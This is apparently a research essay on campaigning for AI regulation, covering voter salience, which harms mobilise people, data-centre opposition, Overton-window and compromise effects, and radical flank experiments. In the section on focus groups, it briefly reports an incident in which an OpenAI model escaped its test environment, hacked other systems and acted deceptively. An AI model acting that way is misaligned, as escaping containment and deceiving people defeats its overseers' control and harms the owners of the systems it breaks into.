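A survey question that offers only AI policies cannot measure salience, because respondents don't have to weigh AI against the cost of housing or healthcare. Voters also don't have to give anything up to answer it, such as an afternoon of their time or a preferred candidate.

Most US voters already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority when the present campaigns began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters in which 70 per cent agreed. At about the same time, AI safety experts were telling Elmore that the issue had no salience. Both could be true, because people can agree that an issue should be a priority without thinking about it much.

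By June 2026, 74 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue, but many of them may have no plans to change their own vote. These polls all predate the November 2026 midterm elections, so they cannot show where AI ranked among the issues that decided people's votes.

One experiment shows how sharply interest can fall when people have to act. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for the technology, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents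 could then choose one of three matching petitions, and at the end of the survey they received a link to sign it on Change.org.

In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. Across the whole sample, almost 43 per cent said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent signed. Battiston and colleagues note that 3 per cent of the US population would still amount to 6.8 million signatures. However, their respondents were already online, had just spent several minutes thinking about AI and had a link in front of them, none of which a campaigner could count on with the general public.

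The statements changed opinions more than they encouraged action. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But people who read an optimistic or balanced statement became about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The statements also reduced support for the petitions at the two extremes.

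Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why AI has not polarised voters. Parties look for issues that divide the public and excite their own side, but these messages tended to bring people's views closer together. The pessimistic message had more effect on people who started out hopeful about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who started out worried. A politician who raises the subject may therefore soften supporters' views without getting them to act. The researchers also suggest that parties hesitate to commit to a position because nobody is sure who will gain or lose from the technology.

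The result fits the AI politics of 2024 better than the debates of 2026. The statements were about jobs and automation, and none included a demand for a pause or a warning about extinction. They also came from a fictional politician. A party leader might provoke a more partisan reaction, because voters would know which party the message came from.

### Which harms make people act?

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

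The index is probably a relative scale on which the most mobilising harm scores 100, since environmental harms cannot have moved every reader. The essay describes the index only as a measure of willingness to act. The scores therefore rank the harms, but extinction risk's score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act on it, or that it moved a seventh as many people as environmental harms did.

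More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. That is far above the 3 per cent in the three-country experiment, but the studies used different texts in different countries more than a year apart. The higher figure also covers the whole trial, so it does not show that people who read about extinction refused to sign.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act on a harm that was already happening, or one that threatened someone they felt responsible for. Social Change Lab has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, so sceptics may want another group to repeat a study that puts environmental harms first. The study was preregistered, though, which limits how far the researchers could adjust the analysis after seeing the results.

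Other research matches the bottom of the ranking more closely than the top. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised people most and those about existential risk least. The paper suggests three reasons why existential risk came last: people push away thoughts of their own death, they find it hard to imagine very rapid change, and a story in which everyone dies leaves them nobody to rescue.

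People won't necessarily act on the harm that frightens them most. Social Change Lab also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, as Transformer reported in *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. But someone alarmed by military drones may have no idea what to do about them, whereas someone worried about a data centre can go to a planning meeting at a set time and place.

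Environmental messages can also weaken support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. If campaigners make electricity use their main complaint, companies can answer with promises of cleaner power and more efficient grids.

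### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics of the AI safety movement have long worried that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who saw warnings about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, and their concern about present harms did not fall.

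This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that people have a fixed amount of concern and the risk of extinction uses it up. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, points out that institutions might be distracted even if individuals are not. A legislature has limited committee time and a foundation has a limited budget, so one danger could displace another. Hoes and Gilardi measured individual concern, so their results cannot settle whether institutions are distracted.

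Their result also fits with the extinction message's low score in the Social Change Lab trial. A warning can make people more worried about catastrophe without making them do anything. The main drawback of leading a campaign with extinction may be that it produces fewer petition signatures and phone calls than another message would.

People can support moderate AI rules without believing in catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in the first round backed six measures, including incident reporting, federal testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they feared a future disaster. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

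The first script argued that AI poses a catastrophic risk by quoting warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the quotations with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious credits the incident with making catastrophe plausible, but it also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to measure the effect. If the finding holds up, real accidents may do more than repeated warnings to make the risk of extinction believable.

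Elites may also respond differently from the public. The essay that reports the Social Change Lab trial argues against leading with extinction risk, but it also credits the campaign group ControlAI with using that risk to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

### Data-centre campaigns and AI safety marches

A member of Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (June 2025), described resistance to AI as scattered and local, without the common cause that turned separate environmental complaints into a climate movement. Opposition to data centres has since grown much larger, but it remains local. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres in 2026, and their number more than doubled in the first three months of the year. The essay estimates that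 opposition stalled projects worth more than $156 billion in 2025 and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in early 2026. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) gives a lower total, over $100 billion, and adds that local moratoriums are spreading.

Protests about AI itself are tiny by comparison. In February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new British group, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the day, including a public assembly afterwards. PauseAI's previous London protest had drawn a few dozen. In *one year of pauseai uk*, PauseAI UK called the march the largest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. Transformer noted in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the crowd at a San Francisco area protest the same year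 could have fitted into a couple of train carriages.

Even the London march depended on people with other concerns. Its organisers brought PauseAI's members together with artists, critics of corporate power and environmental campaigners, and marchers often mentioned data centres and water. A group that coordinated data-centre demonstrations elsewhere in Britain that weekend also supported the march. Elmore recommended this kind of broad coalition, though many of its members may care little about a pause on frontier AI.

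The difference in size does not prove that people reject the message about extinction. A small-town petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project, but signing a petition takes less effort than joining a march. The Pennsylvania campaign also had a much easier target, because residents can lobby a council whose members live nearby, and the council can refuse one application without a new national law. A company refused in one town can build in another, so the value of a stalled project is a poor measure of how much the campaign has slowed AI.

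Local opponents also want different things from people who worry about frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), polled about 2,200 registered voters in July. Eighty per cent said that large technology companies had too much power over local communities in data-centre negotiations, and 78 per cent wanted data-centre companies to pay for the electricity grid upgrades their facilities need. Paying for those upgrades would not prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model.

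The local campaigns have nonetheless moved into electoral politics, which the marches have not yet done on a comparable scale. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado ran for local office opposing a $165 billion data centre, with an endorsement from Sanders, who also sponsors the superintelligence ban. Such alliances could persuade new voters to support AI regulation, but could also make the issue look partisan. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 44 per cent of Democrats would refuse a local data centre even with safeguards, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Republicans who support audits of AI models may not want to join a coalition that also opposes local data centres.

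## Does proposing an extreme policy make a moderate one look reasonable?

In survey experiments, proposing an extreme policy usually makes a moderate one look slightly more reasonable. People rate a moderate policy as closer to the centre when they see it beside a more extreme one, and some switch to supporting the moderate policy. Researchers found this with issues such as immigration and the minimum wage. Nobody appears to have published the same test with AI policies.

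By 2018, psychologists had been studying closely related effects for decades, and a political scientist had directly tested the claim that proposing an extreme policy makes a moderate one look reasonable. Yet the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wrote that year, in *The Philosophical Overton Window*, that he had looked for research behind the popular version of the Overton window and was disappointed to find none.

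### Judging a policy against a range

In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci argued that people judge how large, heavy or wrong something is against the range of examples they have in mind. In one of his studies, people judged the same misdeeds more leniently when the list also contained much nastier ones. The simplest version of the idea fits in one line:

judged extremity = (policy − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

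A policy's score is its position in the range of proposals under discussion, from 0 for the mildest to 1 for the strictest. On a scale where higher numbers mean stricter AI rules, an audit law might be at 6. If the mildest proposal is at 2 and the strictest is at 7, the law scores (6 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.8. If somebody then proposes a ban at 10, the same law's score falls to (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5, the middle of the range.

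Opponents of regulation can also stretch the range. If a company responds to the ban by proposing to repeal the few existing rules, which would be at 0 on this scale, the audit law's score rises back to 0.6.

Taken literally, the formula implies that a more extreme demand always makes the audit law look more moderate. A demand at 18 would cut the law's score to 0.25, and one at 42 would cut it to 0.1. People surely stop responding at some point, because they can dismiss a ridiculous proposal and go on judging by the old range. That would fit Yglesias's view that bad ideas do not help more moderate ones. The formula has no term for credibility, so campaigners cannot use it to work out how extreme a demand can be before people dismiss it.

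In Parducci's full theory, people also judge an example by its rank, meaning how many of the others are milder and how many are stricter. An audit law should therefore seem milder when five other proposals are stricter than when only one is, even if the strictest proposal is the same in both cases. If the theory is right, several groups calling for a pause could do more than one group to make audits seem mild.

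### The pull of the middle option

Range effects change how a policy looks, but an extreme option can also change what people choose. An option often becomes more popular when it is in the middle, which is called the compromise effect. In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, people choosing between two Minolta cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, split evenly. In another group, which could also choose a third camera at about $470, 57 per cent took the $240 camera and the rest divided about equally between the other two.

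The $240 camera's share rose only 7 percentage points, because some buyers chose the most expensive camera. Among people who bought one of the two cheaper cameras, though, the share choosing the $240 model rose from half to nearly three-quarters. Proposing a ban on superintelligence could have the same mixed effect on support for audits. It might win over some people who would otherwise have wanted something weaker, but lose others who decide they prefer the ban.

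A camera shopper also chooses with all three models on the shelf, but legislators usually vote yes or no on a single bill, and by then the ban may no longer be an option.

People's dislike of extremes may also help explain anchoring. According to *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), which reports seven studies, the first number people hear makes estimates far from it feel more extreme, and people avoid answers that feel too extreme. If policy works the same way, a loud demand for a ban might make having no regulation at all feel extreme. That would help moderate proposals such as audits even if they looked no milder than before, but it stretches a finding about numerical estimates a long way.

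### Simonovits's six experiments

In 2017, the political scientist Gábor Simonovits published six survey experiments that applied range theory to politics. About 4,000 people took part, according to Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy*. Some came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where liberals are overrepresented.

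Simonovits showed all respondents two moderate policies on an issue, one liberal and one conservative. Some respondents, chosen at random, also saw an extreme policy.

| Issue | Moderate policies | Extreme liberal policy | Extreme conservative policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Make it somewhat easier, or somewhat harder | No limits | A complete ban |
| Welfare | Increase it slightly, or cut it slightly | A radical increase | Abolition |
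| Abortion | Legal in most cases, or illegal in most cases | Always legal | A complete ban |
| Federal minimum wage | Raise it to $10.10, or keep it at $7.25 | $15.10 | $5.10 |

Respondents placed the policies on an ideological scale and ranked them by preference. On every issue, an extreme policy made the moderate one on its own side look more centrist. For example, people who read a proposal to abolish welfare were more likely to see a small cut as the centrist choice. They also became more likely to prefer the small cut to its rival on the other side. The effect worked in both directions, so campaigners for open borders and for closed borders could each use it.

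Reason calls the effects "relatively small", and the minimum wage question suggests why. If respondents had considered only the policies in the survey, $10.10 would have been at the top of the range, with a score of 1. Adding $15.10 would have cut its score to (10.10 − 7.25) / (15.10 − 7.25), or about 0.36. But American fast-food workers had been striking for a $15 wage since 2012, so many respondents had probably already heard that figure. An experiment can do little to widen the range of policies people consider if they already know of the extreme one. Experiments on AI policy may now have the same problem, because many voters have already heard calls to pause or ban AI.

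In his first four experiments, Simonovits asked respondents to place their own views on the same scale as the policies, and he found no sign that the extreme policies changed those views. Support for a moderate policy can still rise, because a policy that looks more centrist also looks closer to what a centrist voter wants.

Suppose a voter at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 sees an audit law as a 7.5 and no regulation as a 3. The law is 2.5 points away and no regulation is 2 points away, so the voter narrowly prefers no regulation. If news of a proposed ban makes the law look like a 6.5, the law is only 1.5 points away and the voter switches to it. The news doesn't change the choice of a voter at 9, who already backed the law, or a voter at 1, who still rejects it. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many people are close to indifferent between the two policies.

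A contrast effect may win AI campaigners few extra voters, because 78 per cent of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's June survey already chose safeguards over no regulation. The effect might matter more among legislators, if they see audits as further from the centre than their voters do.

The result is also narrower than the change Overton wanted, which was for people to accept ideas they had once rejected. Simonovits's respondents described the policies differently but kept their opinions of them. This effect might wear off once the extreme proposal drops out of the news, but Simonovits's one-off surveys cannot show whether it does.

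The closest thing to a replication comes from Israel, which has many parties instead of two. *The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions* (Waismel-Manor and Simonovits, 2017) reports three survey experiments in which voters consistently saw a candidate or party as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared alongside. Simonovits worked on both studies, so this is not an independent check. The pattern does not always extend to support for campaign groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that a radical agenda alone did not make a movement's moderate faction more popular.

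### Asking for too much first

People who defend extreme demands often also cite the door-in-the-face technique from psychology. Someone makes a request so large that the other person refuses, then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. Arthur Conmy, an AI researcher, suggested in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that extreme AI safety demands followed by moderate ones could be an example.

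Robert Cialdini and his colleagues introduced the technique in 1975. They asked university students to take a group of boys from a juvenile detention centre to the zoo for two hours. Students who had first refused to volunteer at the centre for two hours a week over two years agreed to the zoo trip about three times as often as students who heard only the smaller request. Cialdini attributed this to reciprocity, meaning that the person refusing feels obliged to give way because the person asking has backed down.

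The finding has held up well. Oliver Genschow and his colleagues made the same requests of 410 people on the University of Cologne campus and got nearly the same pattern, as he describes in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The average effect across studies is modest, though. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) pooled 89 comparisons of what people agreed to do and found a correlation of 0.14 between the technique and agreement. Across 53 comparisons of what people actually did, the correlation was 0.08. If about half of all participants comply, those correlations amount to differences of roughly 14 and 8 percentage points. An earlier review from the University at Buffalo (2012) found no statistically significant effect on what people did.

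AI campaigns rarely meet the conditions under which the door-in-the-face technique works. *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request* (Terrier, Joule and Marfaing, 2011) states that the same person must make both requests, face to face, for the same good cause. PauseAI asks for a pause, while other organisations ask for audits or incident reports. Most voters learn about these proposals from the news, so they never refuse a first request.

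A large first request might make people less likely to agree to a smaller one from a different organisation. *To comply or not comply* (1975) reports an experiment in which researchers asked 32 people to answer 50 survey questions, expecting them to refuse. A different public service organisation then asked them to answer 30. Twenty-two per cent agreed, compared with 33 per cent of people who had received no earlier request. The researchers had predicted this because they thought that people who refuse once come to see themselves as people who refuse such requests. But the result is weak evidence, because 22 per cent of 32 is seven people, about four fewer than would have agreed at the comparison group's rate.

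Terrier and colleagues also ran an experiment that casts doubt on the idea that door-in-the-face works through contrast. A volunteer for a French charity asked 168 women at the University of Provence to help on one Saturday. Most were first asked to volunteer every weekend for at least a year, and all of those women refused. The researchers varied only what the volunteer said about people who refuse.

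| What the volunteer did first | Agreed to help on one Saturday |
|---|---|
| Made no large request | 29% |
| Made the large request without comment | 52% |
| Said that refusing was understandable | 31% |
| Said that refusing was hard to understand | 74% |

The effect almost disappeared when the volunteer excused people for refusing the large request. If people had agreed to one Saturday only because it looked small beside a year of weekends, this remark should have made little difference, because the large request was the same size every time. Terrier and colleagues think that refusing creates an uncomfortable tension, perhaps from guilt or fear of looking selfish, and that agreeing to the smaller request relieves it. Each group had only 42 people, but the gap between 31 and 74 per cent is too wide to attribute to chance.

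The closest political equivalent is a meeting in which a constituent asks a legislator to support a pause, is refused, and then asks for a vote for an audit bill. If the Provence result carries over, a constituent who politely says they understand the refusal loses most of the advantage of asking for the pause first. But acting baffled by the refusal would be risky, because campaigners need to meet the same legislator again, whereas the charity's volunteer met each student only once.

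The technique can also backfire. The University of Texas at Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes three experiments with 710 people. Those who tended to think abstractly were less likely than concrete thinkers to grant a small request, such as a $10 donation, after refusing a large one. Both groups usually agreed when the researchers made only the small request. Erin Burgoon, one of the researchers, called the technique "a riskier strategy than simply making an outright request".

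### Making a milder view safer to voice

An outspoken campaigner could help moderate policy without changing how anybody sees it. A scientist or congressional aide may already favour audits but keep quiet for fear of sounding alarmist. Once other people are publicly demanding a ban, calling for audits attracts less attention and carries less risk. Unlike in a preference cascade, the scientist may benefit even while disagreeing with everyone who wants a ban.

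People do seem to be more open about their political views when they see signs that others accept them. Valentim (2021) studied postwar social norms in Western democracies against expressing certain political views, and found that people more readily admit to supporting radical-right parties once those parties have won seats in parliament. Winning seats is a much stronger sign of acceptance than a march or an open letter, so a campaign for an AI pause may do much less to make its sympathisers willing to speak openly.

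In *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse*, Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart (2026) simulate online arguments in which users face a social penalty for expressing views outside the range they remember hearing. The default version has 100 simulated users, each of whom remembers the last 50 views they heard from others. The researchers call the remembered range the "soft" Overton window because it shifts with the conversation. Their "hard" window represents a platform's fixed rules about acceptable speech.

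The penalty has a large effect on what the simulated users say. When a user considers a new view, the chance of expressing it is

1 / (1 + e^(−10g)),

where g is how much better off the user would be with the new view than with their current one. Suppose a user has heard views between −2 and 2 and is considering a 3. If the new view would make the user better off by 0.2, the chance of saying it is about 88 per cent. But 3 lies outside the remembered range, and at the default penalty of 0.5 the gain of 0.2 becomes a loss of 0.3. The chance drops to about 5 per cent. If somebody else then says 4, the view at 3 falls inside the range, the penalty disappears and, other things being equal, the chance returns to 88 per cent.

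Users in the model also react to the person who said 4. They treat people whose views are unusually far from their own as an out-group and try to differ from them. The default settings give more weight to differing from the out-group than to agreeing with one's own side, so hearing a 4 can make a 3 safer to say but less appealing to hold. The benefit is also temporary, because the 4 drops out of a user's memory once they have stored 50 newer views. The penalty then returns unless somebody has said something similar in the meantime.

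The simulation is not evidence about how people behave, because its users fall silent outside the soft window only because the researchers programmed them to. Klingborg and colleagues built the model to study how platforms might reduce polarisation. They never used it to test the effect of an outspoken campaigner, and they describe their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. The model is still useful for showing how campaigners might widen the window. They would have to keep campaigning, and the effect of making it easier to speak would have to outweigh the effect of putting people off.

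### From a survey to a real campaign

Simonovits's respondents read short, anonymous policy statements, but real demands come from people, and voters may dislike those people for making them. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences* reports experiments in which about 2,000 people in the United States and 2,000 in Israel chose between fictional candidates. Taking an extreme position or talking in a rigid, dogmatic style reduced a candidate's support by 16 percentage points on average, and voters punished candidates from their own party as well as the other one. Extreme candidates may therefore make more moderate candidates look centrist while losing support themselves.

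Voters may punish extremism less in real elections than in surveys. Reason also describes a study of presidential elections from 1948 to 2012 by the political scientist Marty Cohen and colleagues, which found that ideology made very little difference after accounting for the economy and other conditions. The largest effect they found was in 1980, when worries about Ronald Reagan's conservatism may have given Jimmy Carter an extra 1.3 per cent of the vote. People answering a survey have little besides the candidates' positions to judge them by, but when they vote in an election they may care more about their wages.

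Simonovits's surveys also included no opposing arguments. Respondents who saw "somewhat easier" immigration next to "no limits" did not hear an opponent warn that the first would lead to the second. A lobbyist who opposes an AI audit bill can warn that it would lead to a ban, which encourages people to see the two policies as similar instead of contrasting them.

The effect may be even weaker on legislators. Survey respondents answered within minutes of reading the extreme policy, but a bill can take years to pass, and the effect may fade in that time. A bill's sponsors, definitions or penalties may also matter more to a legislator than how moderate it looks. Legislators who work on AI already know the full range of proposals, so another extreme one should change their views less than it changes those of a voter who has never thought about the subject.

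A fairly simple experiment could test the effect on AI policy. Researchers could randomly assign one group to rate an audit law alone, a second to rate it alongside a ban on superintelligence, and a third to rate it alongside both the ban and an opponent's claim that audits are the first step towards the ban. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of adding the ban, and the third would show how much of any benefit remains when an opponent links the two policies. Researchers could ask everyone again a month later, without mentioning the ban, to see whether the effect lasts.

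## Do radical groups raise or lower support for moderate ones?

Radical groups sometimes slightly raise support for moderate ones, but the largest experiment on the question found no benefit. In the experiments that found a benefit, it came from radical tactics such as blockades and property damage. Some historical studies also credit radical goals or rhetoric, but two experiments that tested radical demands separately found no clear effect on support for moderates. This distinction matters for AI because its campaign groups differ mostly in their demands rather than their tactics.

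### Haines and the civil rights movement

Haines argued in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* that growing black radicalism helped the mainstream civil rights organisations. Many people believed that radicals had instead hurt them by provoking a white backlash.

Haines's main evidence was the money seven organisations received between 1952 and 1970 from outside supporters, including foundations, churches, companies and the government. He ranked the organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. The moderates' outside income generally grew from 1957, and the whole movement's income rose sharply during the 1960s. After 1965, the income of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, another radical group, generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors more willing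 to fund the moderates.

Haines's data are poor. Morgan (1990) reports in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46 per cent of the income figures are estimates or missing. Haines also had no figures for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although he argued that their growing appeal made the moderates more acceptable.

Complete accounts would not settle the matter either. Donors may have given more because sympathy for civil rights was growing anyway. Simpson and colleagues point out that cause and effect could also run the other way, because a group may turn to radical tactics when a moderate rival is already winning most of the attention and support.

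Haines also cited the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed during a racial crisis and which met old demands of the moderate organisations. He argued that officials who had to choose between moderate and radical demands chose the moderate ones. California's legislators later made a similar choice when they preferred a privacy bill to a stricter ballot initiative. But the Black Panthers cannot have helped to pass either civil rights law, because Huey Newton and Bobby Seale founded the party in 1966.

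Several studies of other American movements support Haines's conclusion. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) cite Jo Freeman's finding that lesbian and socialist feminists strengthened the bargaining position of the more moderate National Organization for Women. They also warn that most such studies look at a single movement. William Gamson, by contrast, examined a random selection of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were pursuing the same interests.

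### Two experiments that separate tactics from agenda

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments to test cause and effect, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Everyone read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics, and the researchers randomly chose which of these four versions each participant read. The second group was moderate, and its description was the same for everyone.

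In the animal rights experiment, the moderate agenda called for better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, while the radical one called for people to stop consuming animals entirely. Moderate activists held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Radical activists blocked traffic, covered meat delivery trucks in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Radical activists in that experiment damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

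| First group's agenda | First group's tactics | Support for the moderate animal rights group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one. People were also more willing to sign a petition or attend an event for the moderate climate group. These effects are small, each about a seventh of a standard deviation, so the answers of people who read about radical tactics overlapped almost completely with those of people who read about moderate tactics.

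The results fit a contrast effect. A group that lobbies and holds peaceful demonstrations looked less radical beside stone-throwers, and participants who saw it as less radical identified with it and supported it more. Simpson and colleagues measured perceived radicalism and identification but did not manipulate them, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

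Radical tactics sharply reduced support for the groups that used them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. The tactics did not change people's wider attitudes to animal rights, such as their willingness to eat less meat. Simpson and colleagues also found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for climate policies.

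### Why did a radical agenda make so little difference?

Reading about a radical agenda barely changed average support for the moderate groups. Support went from 5.11 to 5.15 in the animal rights experiment and from 71.0 to 71.5 in the climate one, and both differences could easily be due to chance. People also identified slightly more with the moderate group in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate one.

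Participants noticed the agenda. Support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all consumption of animals, twice the drop that radical tactics caused. But participants didn't hold the agenda against the second group or give that group credit for being milder.

If the same applies to AI, demanding a pause may lose PauseAI some supporters while barely changing support for groups that want audits. The demand would then neither help those groups much by making audits look mild, as some campaigners hope, nor hurt them much by association, as some critics expect.

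The finding is hard to reconcile with Simonovits's experiments, in which extreme policies made moderate ones look more centrist. One explanation is that Simonovits asked people to compare policies, while Simpson and colleagues asked them to judge organisations. Their moderate climate group mostly educated the public and developed best practices for local communities. It had no timetable for ending fossil fuel use, so people had no slower timetable to compare with a demand to end it within a year. People can compare an AI audit law with an AI ban much more directly.

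The moderate groups also had little room to look milder, because participants already rated these groups' agendas at only about 2 out of 7 and 21 out of 100 for radicalness.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that people judge a group more by what it does than by what it says. An outsider may treat a mission statement as public relations but a damaged building as reliable evidence of what the group is like. If they are right, a bill to ban superintelligence might affect people more than a campaign group's call for a ban, because introducing a bill is an action.

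The radical agendas in the experiments were also less extreme than the radical tactics. In the climate experiment, participants rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the moderate ones on a 100-point scale, but the radical agenda only 26 points more radical than the moderate one. If support for the moderate group rose in proportion to these gaps, the radical agenda should have added about 2 points, which is too little for an experiment with 1,656 people to detect reliably.

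PauseAI most resembles the group with a radical agenda and moderate tactics. When the first group had that combination, support for the moderate animal rights group was 0.22 points higher, and support for the moderate climate group 1.8 points higher, than when the first group was moderate in both agenda and tactics. Both differences may be due to chance, but they are in the direction pause campaigners hope for. The experiments therefore suggest that radical demands don't have a large effect, but they don't rule out a small one.

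Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favours contrast. Participants read about the moderate group only minutes after the radical one, so the comparison was fresh. After a longer gap, people might have forgotten the details and remembered only that animal rights activists are extreme. Participants also heard no opponent claim that the two groups were the same, as an industry lobbyist might.

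### Experiments with less encouraging results

Radical tactics can also damage the cause that radical and moderate groups share. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff report three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic, damaging property and using inflammatory rhetoric, reduced support because they made people identify less with the movement. Activists were still willing to use them because they thought the tactics would win over the public. The tactics that attract attention also tend to drive people away, which Feinberg and his colleagues call the activist's dilemma.

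Feinberg and Willer also worked with Simpson on the experiments, and the two sets of results are compatible because people can turn against protesters who block a road and still think better of a separate group that doesn't.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* is the most serious challenge to Simpson and colleagues. The study presented a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens with a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and compared their reactions with those of a control group. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the drop was larger when the protest was more extreme.

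The French researchers found no evidence that a more moderate climate group benefited. They had about three times as many participants as the two American experiments combined, so they should have been able to detect an effect as large as the one Simpson and colleagues reported. They also registered their plan in advance, so it is hard to dismiss the result as an accident of sampling or analysis. Perhaps the radical flank effect depends on the country or on how researchers describe the two groups. Either possibility would make the effect less useful to campaigners, who cannot control how newspapers describe the groups.

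In two further experiments, radical tactics reduced support only for the radicals themselves. In *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens gave 1,698 people in Germany a fictional news report about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version, the protesters demonstrated in a park. In another, they blocked the street next to it, and in a third, a driver also tried to drag one of them away. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 for the demonstration, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the angry driver. Support for their demands hardly differed between the versions.

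Feelings towards Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group, did not change either, so this experiment found neither kind of radical flank effect. Joly and colleagues recruited volunteers online. Two-thirds were men, and the sample leaned left. The participants had also seen years of news about activists gluing themselves to roads. Of those who read about the demonstration in the park, 23 per cent later said the activists had blocked the street. A single made-up article may not change what people think of such a famous movement.

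Nylund and his colleagues got a similar result with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), participants thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but no less of the wider climate movement.

### A stronger result in Britain than in America

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, got different results from two very similar experiments. Participants read a fake newspaper article about a movement that was peaceful, violent, or split between a peaceful group and a violent one. In the British experiment (485 people), the movement opposed a university's cuts to sustainable catering. A violent flank made people more willing to donate to the peaceful group and join its protests. In the American experiment (455 people), the movement opposed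 fracking in Uintah County, Utah. The violent group lost support, but the peaceful one did not clearly gain any.

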